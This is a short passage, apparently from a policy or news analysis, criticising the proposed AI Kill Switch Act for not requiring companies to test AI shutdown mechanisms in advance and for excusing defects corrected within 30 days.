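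The AI Kill Switch Act also contains few provisions to ensure that the switches would work. The sponsors' text of 13 July requires companies to maintain the ability to shut a system down but does not expressly require them to test it beforehand. Officials would verify a shutdown only after a company reported that it had carried out an order. The department could add tests through its annual rules, and it would have to publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days. The bill also excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them, so a company whose switch failed in an emergency because of such a defect might face no penalty.
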